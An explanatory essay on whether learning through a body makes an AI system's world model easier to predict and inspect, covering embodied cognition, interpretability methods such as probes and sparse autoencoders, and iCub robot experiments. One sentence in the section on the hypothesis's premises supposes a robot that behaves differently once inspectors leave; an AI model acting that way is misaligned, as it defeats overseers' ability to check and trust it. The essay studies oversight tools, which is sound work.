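# Does learning through a body make an AI system's world model easier to predict and inspect?

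## What is the hypothesis, and what would count as an inspectable world model?

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy, psychology and robotics that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the world, not just on the brain or program. These views developed in opposition to an older one, that the mind works like a computer. In the older view, the nervous system turns sensory stimulation into internal symbols and transforms them according to rules, while the body supplies the inputs and carries out the resulting actions. Embodied theorists think the body does more than this, but they disagree about how much.

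The debate began with people and animals, but it now extends to artificial intelligence because engineers train neural networks both with and without bodies. A large language model learns mostly from text, while a robot's network can learn from cameras, touch sensors and joint angles as its arm moves. If a learner's concepts depend on its body, an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a system before people rely on it, might be able to predict from the body what the network will represent. If the body is humanlike, those representations might also be familiar, and easier to interpret than a language model's. Parts of this idea appear in robotics. The designers of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, expected a humanlike body to matter for the mind they hoped to build. *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, a 2025 press release from the Okinawa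 Institute of Science and Technology, suggests that embodied learning could make AI safer, in part "by improving transparency".

### How much does the body matter?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* divides the field into three theses, which have very different implications for inspecting an AI system.

The mildest claim is that the body shapes concepts, so organisms with different bodies would understand the same surroundings differently. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued for this from metaphor. People understand unfamiliar things through familiar ones (an election is a race), and this chain has to end somewhere. Lakoff and Johnson think it ends at concepts that come from moving a human body. Their example is "up", because almost every movement an upright creature makes changes or maintains its vertical orientation. They thought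 a spherical being could not form some of our concepts. There is no such being to test this on, and the encyclopedia calls the claim speculative.

Laboratory evidence for the same thesis is firmer but more modest. When psychologists asked whether a pan was the right way up, people answered faster with the right hand if the handle pointed right, although the handle was irrelevant to the question. Reading the word "kick" activates brain areas that control kicking. The psychologists Mahon and Caramazza reply that activity may simply spread from a concept to things associated with it, so that the motor activity accompanies the meaning of "kick" without being part of it. If they are right, an overseer can infer less about a learner's concepts from its body than one might hope. Abstract concepts are also a problem for the thesis, because it is hard to say which movements belong to a concept like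 "justice".

A stronger thesis holds that the body is part of thinking. In the encyclopedia's analogy, the body is like the baking powder in a scone, whereas traditional cognitive science treats it like the oven, which also makes the scone rise but is not part of it. Some philosophers extend the thesis to objects. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and consults it as other people consult memory, and they counted the notebook as part of his mind. Critics reply that using a tool does not make it part of the user, just as an axe does not become part of the woodcutter. An overseer does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view some of the information that steers behaviour can be outside the network, and examining the network will not reveal it.

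The most radical thesis is that a body in constant contact with the world makes internal models unnecessary. The standard example is James Watt's centrifugal governor. As a steam engine speeds up, a spindle spins faster, weighted balls swing outward and the valve closes; as the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. This keeps the speed steady, although nothing in the device compares the actual speed with a target. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted robots of this sort, which would "use the world as its own model". Some philosophers think even the governor contains representations, so whether it supports the thesis depends on what counts as a representation. A more damaging objection is that some tasks are what Clark and Josefa Toribio call "representation-hungry", such as thinking about unicorns, or about what would happen if one sawed through a tree from the other side. A system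 cannot think about unicorns by sensing them, because there are none. A robot that must fetch a cup from behind a box has a milder version of this problem, because it cannot see the cup.

### Grounding

Much of the appeal of embodiment comes from the symbol grounding problem, an older puzzle about how the symbols inside a system can mean anything to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would face the same problem, because each entry would lead only to more symbols.

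The proposed solution is sensorimotor grounding, in which the learner's own sensing and acting fix what an internal state stands for. Not every symbol has to be grounded directly, since a learner that can pick out horses and stripes by sight could recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes". Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, require more than a link to the senses. They count a model as grounded only if it comes from continuous, open-ended interaction, which excludes a model distilled from data the learner received passively. On their account, humans first learn how the world works and then attach language to that knowledge. Many current robots are developed in the opposite order. Their controllers are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements,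 and engineers usually build these on top of a pretrained language model.

Grounding settles what a state stands for. It leaves open whether an outsider could tell.

### What a world model is

A network's latent state is the set of internal variables it computes between its inputs and outputs. The network has a world model, in the full sense, when some of those variables represent features of the environment and there is a rule for how they change, including in response to the learner's actions. Pezzulo and colleagues use the same two parts in their definition: states and an action-dependent transition model.

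For a robot arm that must pick up a cup, the state part of the world model might include where the cup is, even while the gripper blocks the camera's view. The transition part would predict that a push from the right slides the cup left and that squeezing too hard breaks it. Judging whether the cup is within reach also requires the body model, the part of a world model that represents the learner's own limbs, skin and reach. The body model's share of a world model can vary greatly. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and Pezzulo and colleagues describe recordings from 109 of them in a worm that could not move. The activity still cycled through the patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. They call this a minimal grounded model, and it represents the worm's own movements far more than its surroundings.

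*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition as a conditional probability, in simplified form p(z | h, a), where h is the history of what the agent has observed and done, a is a sequence of actions it might take next, and z is the future state that the model predicts. The predicted state can be almost anything, such as pixels, object positions, or abstract quantities that matter only for the decision, but it must respond correctly when a changes. A model that generates a convincing film of a cup on a table, but generates the same film whatever the gripper does, is "plausible" in the paper's terms but not yet "controllable". A purely reactive controller, which maps each image straight to a movement and predicts nothing, falls outside the definition.

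How would anyone establish that a trained network contains such a thing? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a criterion for the state part, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. Call the real living room w. A camera α turns the room into an image, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity. A person, meanwhile, could summarise the room as a floor plan with the robot's position marked; call that summary φ(w). The network contains the floor plan as a world model if some simple function g recovers it from the internal activity:

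φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The function g has to be simple because an arbitrary function could do the modelling by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. In practice, researchers usually require g to be linear. The summary φ has to be simple too. Since no one can describe a living room mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest choosing φ from functions that a person can reasonably understand.

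That suggestion is sensible, but the criterion only detects world models in human terms. A network might also divide the room up in some way that no person would think to describe, and the test would miss it. Passing the test can therefore show that a network has some human-like content, but not that all of its content is human-like.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. Accurate behaviour is not enough, because a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position without modelling the game. The world model must not already be present in the input. If an external tracking system feeds the cup's coordinates into the robot's network, finding them in the next layer does not show that the network worked them out. The output must not already contain the world model either, as it would if the task were to report where the cup is. Their criterion covers only states and leaves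 the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet it with an accurate map of the table but no rule for what happens when the gripper pushes something.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given quantity from a network's internal states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its use in language networks, and the method also applies directly to robots. Researchers can record a network's activity and the cup's true position during many reaches, fit a linear map from activity to position, and test the map on new reaches. Success shows that the information is present, provided the probe is not computing the position itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends checking this by training the same kind of probe on randomly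 assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original score is weak evidence that the network contains the information. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

Even a sound probe shows only that a quantity can be decoded from a network, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose internal activity has two halves. One half contains a perfect floor plan, but the rest of the network draws only on the other half, so a probe can decode the plan perfectly even though it has no effect on what the network does. Real networks come close to this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports synthetic experiments in which probes recovered a property considerably above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the network's task.

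Researchers therefore use causal interventions, in which they change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. If a direction in the activity of the robot's network encodes the cup's position, shifting the activity along that direction by the equivalent of ten centimetres should make the arm reach ten centimetres to the side. Researchers can also delete the information by subtracting the component of the activity along the probe's direction, or copy activity from one run into another. If deletion leaves behaviour unchanged, the result is ambiguous, because the network may not use the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

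Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and transplants to the same network and got opposite results. They trained an image network to count one to ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. In the final layers, a probe on the parts of the image that held a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. But transplanting that activity from a two-shape image into the run for a one-shape image left the answer at one. In the middle layers, where the probe recovered the count poorly, the same transplant changed the answer to two. An overseer using only the probe would therefore have picked the wrong layers as the ones that determine the answer. The network is small and the task artificial, but the mismatch also appears elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features used by both a probe and the model from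 those used only by the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the probe-only features, which disturbed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

Probes can still be useful. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the problem to sampling noise, which makes even directions the network doesn't use correlate slightly with the target. It finds that probes are largely faithful when researchers penalise large probe weights and choose the strength of the penalty according to how well interventions work. Li and colleagues recount a clear positive case, in which a network learned to predict the next character of product reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable, and when researchers fixed its value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable text to match.

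Probes, and the interventions that depend on them, require somebody to first think of the quantity to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find quantities nobody thought of. It approximates a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activity, the columns of D are the features, and z is a list of weights that are nearly all zero. Researchers then look at what activates each feature and name it. On the cup robot, they might find a feature for "handle hidden from view" that no one had planned to look for. However, Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Features can also miss cases they seem to cover, so one that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific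 feature activates instead. According to the survey, probes and other supervised methods are more reliable for quantities that an overseer can already name.

### Predictable, inspectable, auditable

These tools bear on three properties that are easy to run together. The cup robot keeps them apart.

An AI system's world model is *predictable* if an overseer can foresee its contents from the body, the task and the training, before looking inside. This seems easy for an arm that reliably picks up cups from changing positions, sometimes without a clear view, because it almost has to keep some estimate of where the cup is. But this prediction may be coarse. It doesn't specify whether the arm represents the position in the camera's coordinates, as distances from the shoulder, or as the joint angles that would bring the gripper to the handle.

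The model is *inspectable* if an overseer can read its contents off the system's internal states. For the cup, that means a probe can recover its position in new scenes, and intervening on the same internal state redirects the arm. Prediction doesn't guarantee this, because an overseer can be sure that the system represents the position and still fail to find it. The reverse also happens, when an autoencoder finds a feature that nobody expected.

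A model is *auditable* if it can be checked for errors and omissions well enough to support a decision about the system. Suppose the decision is whether a robot may hand hot tea to hospital patients. Being able to read the cup's position from the model helps a little, but the overseer also needs to know how far the estimate drifts when a sleeve covers the cup, whether the model represents heat at all, and whether it detects that a patient's hand has started to shake. Omissions are the hardest to check, because a failed probe for temperature does not prove that the model leaves temperature out. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, along with judging alignment or safety from probing results.

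### The hypothesis as an argument

With these terms, the hypothesis that learning through a body makes a world model easier to predict and inspect becomes an argument with four premises:

1. A learner's body and environment largely fix what its world model represents.
2. A human-like body yields human-like content.
3. Human-like content is easier to decode from a network than other content.
4. What overseers can decode covers what they need to know.

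Supporting the hypothesis requires showing that a robot's network is easier to predict and inspect than a language model's, and that the body is the reason. The robot's network need not be transparent. The claim about the body is easy to neglect, but network size could also explain the difference. Networks in robotics experiments are often small, and small networks may be easier to read whatever they learned from. OIST itself attributes the visibility of its robot model's latent state to a relatively shallow architecture.

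Each premise can fail while the others hold. Two identical arms with identical training might learn different representations, which would mean the body had not fixed the content. For networks in general, Barez and colleagues find decent support for the view that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, but weaker support for the view that their internal representations converge, and recent studies have found that the usual measures of similarity are fragile. The task could also shape the representations more than the body does. The same arm might need to represent a cup's colour if it sorts cups, and the level of the liquid if it fills them.

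A body can determine what a world model represents without making those representations human-like. A robot vacuum's wheels and bumper may determine very exactly what its network represents, but that could be only drivable and undrivable floor, with no concept of a cup. Even a human-shaped body might not be enough to make the representations human-like. A humanoid robot has hands but doesn't get thirsty, so its network may represent a cup as a graspable cylinder and never as something to drink from.

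A network can have human-like content, meaning that its states stand for the same things a person's do, and still be hard to decode. A person and a robot could both represent the cup's position, but the robot's network might spread it across thousands of units in a pattern that changes with the lighting. Decoding depends on how the network stores the position, and the embodied cognition literature's arguments about human concepts don't establish how an artificial network stores what it represents.

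Finally, everything an overseer can decode might be accurate and causally active but irrelevant to what the overseer needs to know. An overseer could decode exactly how the robot represents the cup, the table and its arm, and still not know whether the robot will behave the same way after the inspectors leave.

Of the three embodied theses, only the mild one, that the body shapes concepts, gives this argument much support. If the body is part of the thinking, inspecting the whole network still misses part of how the system thinks. If the body makes internal models unnecessary, the system need not have a world model to inspect. For example, a soft gripper that steers toward any round dark patch in its camera image and closes on contact may pick up cups very well. But an overseer who probed its controller for the cup's position would recover, at best, a copy of the current image, and would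 have nothing to decode once the cup passed behind a box.

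## What did the iCub's designers expect its body to do for its mind?

The iCub is the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child. A European research consortium called RobotCub designed it in the 2000s to study how cognition develops, and published the drawings and software so that other laboratories could build their own. The designers explained in a series of papers why they gave it a human shape. Their reasoning bears on the first two premises of the hypothesis, that a body largely fixes what a learner represents and that a human-like body yields human-like content. They held nearly the opposite of the third premise, that human-like content is easier to decode.

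### The body

*The iCub humanoid robot* (Metta, Sandini and colleagues, 2008) describes a robot that is 104 cm tall, weighs about 22 kg and has 53 degrees of freedom, the separate movements its motors can control. Each arm has seven, each hand nine, each leg six, the head six and the waist three, so about a third are in the hands. The designers took the limb proportions from ergonomic data and X-ray images, then simulated the robot crawling, sitting and squatting to work out what joints it needed. Two degrees of freedom in the waist would have been enough for crawling, but they added a third so that the robot could reach further with its hands while sitting.

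The iCub has two cameras for eyes and microphones for ears. Gyroscopes and accelerometers in the head sense turning and tilting, somewhat as the inner ear does. Force sensors in the arms and legs measure pushes and twists, and position sensors measure the angles of the joints. The robot's touch-sensitive skin was still being tested in 2008. In *The Design of the iCub Humanoid Robot*, Parmiggiani, Maggiali and colleagues (2012) describe a skin made of small metal pads under a soft layer, with a conductive sheet on top. Pressing the sheet brings it closer to the pads and changes their capacitance (their ability to hold electric charge). The robot's electronics convert this change into an estimate of pressure. The skin later covered most of the body. In *iCub*, Natale, Bartolozzi and colleagues (2017) count 4,488 touch sensors, with only 208 on the hands and 2,620 on the legs and feet.

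Steel cables, called tendons, move many of the iCub's joints. The motor in an ordinary robot arm usually sits at the joint it turns, but a tendon-driven joint has its motor elsewhere. The motor turns a pulley, and a cable connects that pulley to a second one fixed to the limb. A cable can only pull, so a joint powered in both directions needs two. The iCub's shoulder motors are inside its chest, so the arm doesn't have to carry their weight. Most of the hand's motors are in the forearm, like most of the muscles that bend human fingers. Each finger needs only one cable to bend it, because a spring straightens it.

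The 2008 paper lists the hand, shoulder, waist and ankle as tendon-driven, and Parmiggiani and colleagues add the elbow and hip. The major joints have electric motors with harmonic gears, which are compact, have almost no play, and turn the output once for every hundred turns of the motor. But the cables that connect them to the limb are slightly springy. When the arm carries a load or bumps into something, the cable stretches, and the limb can end up at a slightly different angle from the one calculated from the motor's position. A controller that assumes rigid joints will then be wrong about where the arm is. The designers removed the ankle cable from version 2.5, citing "unwanted elasticity", and the repair manual from iCub Tech, the team that maintains the robot, shows the same change. They also deliberately added springs to the knee and ankle of the new legs, but a sensor measures how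 far these springs bend, so the robot's software has access to that information, which it lacked for the cable's stretch.

The iCub's hand has 19 joints and nine motors. Eight motors serve mainly the thumb, index and middle fingers. The ninth bends the ring and little fingers together, flexing six joints at once, so the robot can't curl its little finger without its ring finger. An overseer could therefore predict, before examining any network, that a controller's commands for bending those two fingers will vary along a single dimension. This prediction covers the robot's own hand but not the objects it might hold.

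Most of the iCub's computing happened outside its body. A small computer in the head gathered sensor readings and ran some fast control loops, while a cluster of ordinary machines handled the more demanding computation, including vision and learning. A cord connected the robot to the cluster and also supplied its power. This arrangement doesn't count against embodied theories, because they are about what a system learns from and don't require the processor to be inside the head. It is also convenient for inspection, because anyone with access to the cluster can record its inputs and outputs.

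The iCub's body also differs between versions. *State Estimation for Human Motion and Humanoid Locomotion* (2022) reports that version 2.5 has the same 53 degrees of freedom but weighs close to 33 kg. *iCub3 Avatar System* (2022) describes its successor, which is 125 cm tall and weighs 52 kg. If the body determines the content of the world model, an overseer would need to know whether these changes matter.

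### Why the designers wanted a human shape

An early design paper, *iCub* (2007), set the goal of a robot that would ultimately have the cognitive abilities of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. The designers worked from enaction, a theory that a cognitive system builds its own understanding of the world by acting in it, and did not plan to program those abilities in.

*Enaction as a Conceptual Framework for Developmental Cognitive Robotics* (Vernon, 2010) describes a system that acts, picks up regularities in what happens next, and forms a model from them. The model has to make sense of the system's own experience well enough to predict the results of its actions and keep the system going, but it doesn't have to describe what is really out there. The model's contents depend on the system's history of interaction and on the structure and innate abilities the system starts with, which for a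 robot include its body.

Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007) argue in *The iCub Cognitive Architecture* that if people want a robot whose understanding is compatible with theirs, they have to give it a compatible body. They reason that a system's understanding depends on the actions available to it and on its history of using them. A robot with a very different body would act differently and so have a different history. Lakoff and Johnson made much the same point with their spherical being that could not form some human concepts, but the iCub paper uses it to specify a robot's design.

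Vernon's 2010 paper argues that two agents can share knowledge only if they have compatible bodies and histories, because they settle what things mean by interacting, and if their experiences differ too much they have nothing to agree on. A system that can only affect its surroundings and be affected by them is embodied in a minimal sense. It may do its job well, but its behaviour isn't guaranteed to match human ideas of cognition. Vernon therefore concludes that the robot should be humanoid, and makes this one of nine guidelines for the iCub. He reasons from the theory and doesn't compare robots of different shapes, so his conclusion is about as well supported as the philosophical argument it resembles.

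The designers were not entirely consistent about how much of the shape matters. Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010), in a longer paper also titled *The iCub humanoid robot*, say that a humanoid interacting with people must share with them "representations, motor behaviours and perhaps, even kinematics". They treat shared representations as a firm requirement but matching joints only as a possible one.

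The designers were more confident that hands would matter. According to the 2010 paper, neuroscience suggests that people acquire the concept of an object by handling things, and that language evolved from the brain's system for controlling the hands. This explains why so many of the robot's degrees of freedom are below the wrist. Such a robot might also represent objects in terms of its own actions. For the designers, knowing about a glass means knowing what one's actions will do to it, including that it will break if dropped. They treat affordances, the possibilities for action that an object offers, as basic units of cognition because an affordance joins what the robot perceives to what it can do. An overseer who accepted this view would look in the robot's network for a representation of "can be picked up with one hand" before looking for one of "cylinder".

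The theory also predicts that the robot should learn a model of its own body. As the robot crawls, its surroundings change a lot while its body hardly changes. Metta and colleagues point out that a learner can use this contrast to find where its body ends.

### How much was the body supposed to determine?

The designers' 2008 paper says only that manipulation "plays a fundamental role in the development of cognitive capability". One popular account of the iCub cites the paper as evidence that the form of the human body largely determines a baby's internal model of the world, and that the designers built the robot to test this. The claim about the body is very close to the first premise of the hypothesis, but the quoted sentence doesn't support it. The sentence is about the role of using one's hands in acquiring abilities, and it doesn't cover the form of the whole body or the contents of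 the resulting model. A child might need hands to develop normally and still end up with a world model that depends mostly on the objects available to handle.

The designers make their strongest claim about the mind's content in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007), which says that the categories such a system forms will be "inherently specific to the embodiment". The same sentence says that those categories also depend on the system's history of interactions. The 2010 paper is more explicit that the body is only one influence. An infant starts to reach for things only after several developments have come together, including depth vision, control of posture, muscle strength and the ability to move the arm and hand independently. According to the paper, no single factor determines when a new behaviour appears.

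So an overseer who wanted to predict an iCub's world model from this theory would need to know the robot's history as well as its design. Two robots of the same design, one raised among soft toys and the other among crockery, should come to understand objects differently. The designers also hold that this history can't be skipped. In their view, a system that learns by acting cannot learn faster than events around it unfold, and engineers cannot start it off with advanced learned behaviour. Today's practice of building robot controllers on pretrained language models is very different.

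According to the compatible-body argument, a robot needs a human-like body to reach a human-like understanding. The second premise of the hypothesis requires that such a body be enough, or nearly enough, which the argument doesn't establish. Vernon also wants the robot's development to follow a human infant's, from coordinating eyes and hands, through one-handed and two-handed manipulation, to imitation and gesture. He leaves open whether the body would also have to grow, which the iCub's cannot. Even if the argument is sound, then, it gives an overseer a reason to doubt that a wheeled robot thinks like a person, but much less reason to be confident that a humanoid does.

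According to enaction, things mean something to a system because they affect whether it can keep going. Roboticists usually assume that their robot has unlimited power and never wears out. In a footnote to his paper, Vernon concedes that under these assumptions a robot persists without having to do anything, which makes its autonomy trivial. He thinks enaction will matter more once robots have to look after themselves. But if he is right about where meaning comes from, then however good its hands were, the iCub of 2010 lacked one of the main sources of meaning for humans.

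### "Inaccessible to direct human interpretation"

The 2007 survey compares two traditions in building artificial minds. In the older, cognitivist tradition, a designer usually decides what symbols the system will use and what they stand for. In the emergent tradition, the system's knowledge organises itself through interaction. Neural networks count as emergent, at least in principle, and so do the enactive systems that the iCub's designers wanted to build.

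People can understand a cognitivist system's representations directly, because people chose the vocabulary. The survey mentions a program that watched video of traffic, represented the vehicles' behaviour in terms of situations, and translated the result into logical statements and descriptions in ordinary language. The survey also attributes the tradition's main weakness to this reliance on a designer's vocabulary. The vocabulary suits the conditions the designer had in mind, and the further the system strays from them, the less accurately it can express what it senses. A traffic program with no symbol for a horse would have to describe a loose horse as some sort of vehicle, or leave it out. The designer could add a symbol for horses, but the same problem would recur with the next thing the designer hadn't anticipated.

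Emergent systems are supposed to escape this problem by forming their own categories. But the survey calls their representations "inaccessible to direct human interpretation" for two reasons. They are states of the whole network, spread over many interacting parts, whereas a symbol typically sits in one place. And they have meaning only so far as they help to keep the system going. The survey also reports the view that nobody can have meaningful direct access to the internal representations of hybrid systems that learn what they perceive through their own actions.

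This seems to contradict the compatible-body argument, which the same three people published in the same year. If people can't read a robot's representations, it is hard to see how the robot can share their understanding of the world.

The two claims are compatible, because people mostly understand each other without reading anyone's internal states. A parent who sees a toddler stretch towards a biscuit tin on a high shelf knows what the child wants and can guess that the child will fetch a chair. The parent can do this partly because they were once that small themselves, and a recording of the child's brain activity wouldn't help. The designers' idea of shared meaning is this kind of understanding, which two agents reach by doing things together. It could make a robot's behaviour easier to predict and its mistakes easier to recognise, while leaving its network as hard to read as any other.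 However, a robot's human shape also makes it easy to assume that the understanding is shared before anyone has checked.

Shared concepts could still help with part of inspection. In Li and colleagues' criterion, they would make the summary φ easier to guess, because the overseer could start from what a person would represent in the same situation. They wouldn't make it easier to find the function g that recovers φ from the network's activity.

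The survey is probably too pessimistic about reading these systems. Its objection is to "direct" reading, and a probe is an indirect method. Nobody can look at a list of a network's activations and see a cup, but according to the survey, meaning in neural networks is something an outside observer attributes to the match between the system's states and the world. A probe measures that match. On the survey's account, this would not show what a state means to the system itself, but an overseer who only wants to know where the robot's model places the cup usually doesn't need that.

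The survey also describes how researchers who treat cognition as a dynamical system (a set of quantities that change together over time according to laws) try to capture the overall behaviour of a system with very many parts in a few variables. When this works, an outsider can follow what the system is doing without understanding each part. At the time of the survey, it had worked mainly for fairly simple behaviour, and it doesn't by itself reveal what the variables stand for. Still, it shows that it is sometimes possible to describe a network whose knowledge is spread across it. The survey's claim of inaccessibility came from a theory of what representations are, not from a failed attempt to decode a trained robot.

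### The architecture they built

The iCub's control system was less emergent than the theory behind it. Vernon's 2010 paper describes a preliminary architecture with thirteen components that the designers had chosen and named, including Episodic Memory, Affective State, Attention Selection and Reach & Grasp. The robot learned associations between what it perceived and what it did, and stored them as chains of alternating percepts and actions. It followed the strongest links forward to predict, followed them backward to explain what had happened, and followed weak links forward to imagine something new. When an action turned out as expected, the link became stronger.

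A person could follow these chains without much difficulty because engineers had decided what the parts were and how they connected, and because what the robot learned within them was simple, not because its body was human-like. Vernon says the architecture could not generalize, so the robot could learn what had happened but could not extrapolate to what might happen. Even if this iCub were easier to inspect than a modern language model, that would be little evidence that having a body makes a system easier to inspect.

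The architecture also shows that predictions based on a robot's hardware can be wrong. By 2010 the robot had force sensors, and other experiments had used them, but the architecture's first version took in only sight and hearing from the outside world. An overseer who relied on the parts list would have expected that version to represent how hard the robot was pushing on things, and would have searched it for information it never received.

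## What have experiments on the iCub shown about its learned models?

In later experiments the iCub learned more for itself, including which word goes with which toy, the layout of its skin, the dimensions of its arms, and when something is about to touch it. An outsider can read a length or a probability from most of the resulting models without training a probe. This seems to support the hypothesis, but the models are also very small, and the researchers usually decided beforehand what each part would stand for, so the body is only one possible reason they are easy to read.

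Hoffmann (2021), in *Learning Body Models*, values robots as models of infant development partly because researchers can record and freely manipulate every internal variable, which they can't do with a baby. That access doesn't by itself make a learned model easy to interpret, because anyone who has a language model's weights has the same access and still has to work out what the model's internal states stand for.

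### Posture and the word "modi"

In a well-known test of word learning, a toddler sees one toy on the left and another on the right. The experimenter hides both, draws the toddler's attention to one side and says a new word. Toddlers tend to attach the word to the toy they saw on that side, even though it is hidden when they hear the word. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) gave the iCub a version of this task with a red ball, a yellow cup and the word "modi".

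Their network had one group of artificial neurons for words, one for what the robot saw, and one for its posture, meaning the angles of its eyes, head and torso. The researchers left out any direct connection between words and objects. When the robot turned left and looked down at the ball, the network linked the ball to that posture. When the robot later heard "modi" in the same posture, with no toy in view, the network linked the word to the posture too. Hearing "modi" again would activate the posture neurons, which would activate the neurons for the ball.

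The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, resetting the network before each run, and tested each network four times with both toys in a new place. The robot picked the right toy 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the toys swapped sides during the first presentations, so that neither was linked to a single posture, the score fell to 46%. It fell to 42% when the toys stayed where they were but the robot sat down or stood up just for the naming.

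Nobody had directly tested whether posture matters to children in this way. A rival model also linked words to objects through location, but it made no prediction about posture because "location" could mean either a place in the room or a direction from the body. Morse and colleagues therefore tested 64 toddlers aged about 16 months, 16 in each of four experiments, while a parent held them sitting or standing. Toddlers who kept the same posture up to the test chose correctly 71% of the time. Those who changed posture for the naming scored 41%, almost exactly the same as the robot.

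In a harder version, the experimenter named a toy in full view, but in the place where the learner had previously seen the other toy. The robot chose the named toy on 42% of tests according to the paper's text, or 36% according to a figure caption. When it changed posture for the naming, so that the other toy's association with that place interfered less, it scored 61%. Neither score differed reliably from chance, but they differed from each other. The toddlers showed the same pattern, except that without a posture change they chose the wrong toy significantly more often than chance. Morse and colleagues infer that their model underestimates how strongly toddlers remember the earlier pairing of toy and place.

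The researchers used the way the body entered the robot's network to predict when a different learner would fail. This impressive prediction offers some support for the first premise, that the body largely fixes what a learner represents, but less than it seems to, because the prediction came from the network's wiring. If the researchers had connected the word neurons directly to the visual ones, the same robot could presumably have learned the name without using posture as the link. The researchers also acknowledge other possible explanations for the toddlers' results. The close numerical match is partly due to tuning, since they report the learning rate that best fitted the children's data. A rate about eight times higher gave the same pattern of differences, which is better evidence than the close match.

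The network is very easy to read. The researchers drew a diagram of the connections stronger than 0.05, and one can trace them from "modi" to a posture and from there to a toy. They also plotted the activity of the visual neurons at the moment of the test, so one can see when a run failed because the neurons for the wrong toy were the most active. Few neural networks' mistakes can be explained so completely. But this network handled only one word and two toys, and the researchers had labelled its three groups of neurons before training. If they had given the middle group arbitrary codes for "left" and "right" instead of joint angles, the diagram would have been just as easy to follow.

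### A map of the skin

In a primate's brain, touch signals from the skin arrive in an area that contains a distorted map of the body, often called the homunculus, or "little man". The iCub learned a similar map in *Robotic Homunculus* (Hoffmann, Straka and colleagues, 2018). The robot's map represents 1,928 touch sensors on a grid of 7 by 24 neurons, according to *The homunculus for proprioception* (Gama and Hoffmann, 2019).

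The method is a self-organising map. Each touch produces a pattern of sensor readings, and the algorithm finds the neuron whose connection weights best match that pattern. It then shifts the weights of that neuron and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards the pattern. After many touches, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to neighbouring patches of skin. Researchers can read the map by picking a neuron and marking on a drawing of the robot which sensors it responds to.

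The body determined only part of this map. According to Gama and Hoffmann, there are many ways to lay out a robot's skin on a flat grid. The researchers wanted the order found in primates, so they restricted the region of skin that each group of neurons could learn to represent. Hoffmann's slides for a talk on the project, *The humanoid robot iCub exploring the world using touch*, present the ordinary method first, then add these constraints to get the primate sequence of body parts. The constraints were meant to stand in for genetic predispositions, which is reasonable in a model of the brain, but this means that the map's most human-like feature, the order of its body parts, came from the researchers. An overseer who knew only the robot's skin could have predicted that neighbouring patches would stay together on the map, but not where the arm would be.

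The iCub learned a tidy map of its body, but its own actions contributed nothing to it. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) points out that the training data came either from simulation or from people touching the robot, sometimes two at once.

The researchers then tried to map posture in the same way, with less success. In *The encoding of proprioceptive inputs in the brain*, Hoffmann and Bednarova (2016) used joint angles recorded while a robot watched its own hand, and concluded that the problem might have no proper solution. Skin is a surface, so it fits a flat grid reasonably well. But posture has roughly as many dimensions as there are joints that can move independently, so no flat map can keep all similar postures close together.

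Gama and Hoffmann tried again with a different small humanoid, the Nao. They recorded seven joint angles in 3,216 postures in which it touched its own face, and limited each neuron's input to a few joints. In the clusters devoted to one part of the body, each neuron preferred one joint, but most still responded to a combination. Where clusters overlapped, the neurons responded to all the joints they received, with no preference. They call these results highly preliminary. Still, the network had only sixteen neurons, so small size alone doesn't ensure that each neuron has a simple meaning, and the kind of quantity being represented also matters.

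### Correcting the body model by self-touch

The iCub comes with a body model that its engineers wrote. It describes the robot as a chain of joints, with two lengths and two angles for each step along the chain. To find the hand, software combines these numbers with the current joint readings and calculates the position of each link in turn, from the torso to the fingers. If one of the lengths is slightly wrong, the calculated position of the hand will be wrong.

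Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014) had the robot correct the model by touching its own forearm. The skin registers where the finger lands, the body model predicts where it should have landed, and the mismatch is used to adjust the model. In outline, the algorithm chooses the model's parameters φ to minimise

Σₘ ‖ p(θₘ, φ) − sₘ ‖

where θₘ is the set of joint readings during touch m, p is the contact point that the model calculates from them, and sₘ is the point where the skin registers contact. Hoffmann's slides describe a chain of twelve joints, five in the touched arm and seven in the touching one, which makes 48 parameters. The robot collected the data automatically and needed no external measuring equipment.

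The result is very readable for a learned model, because each parameter is a length or an angle that somebody could compare with the robot. But the engineers' initial model already described the arms as rigid links, and the robot only improved the numbers.

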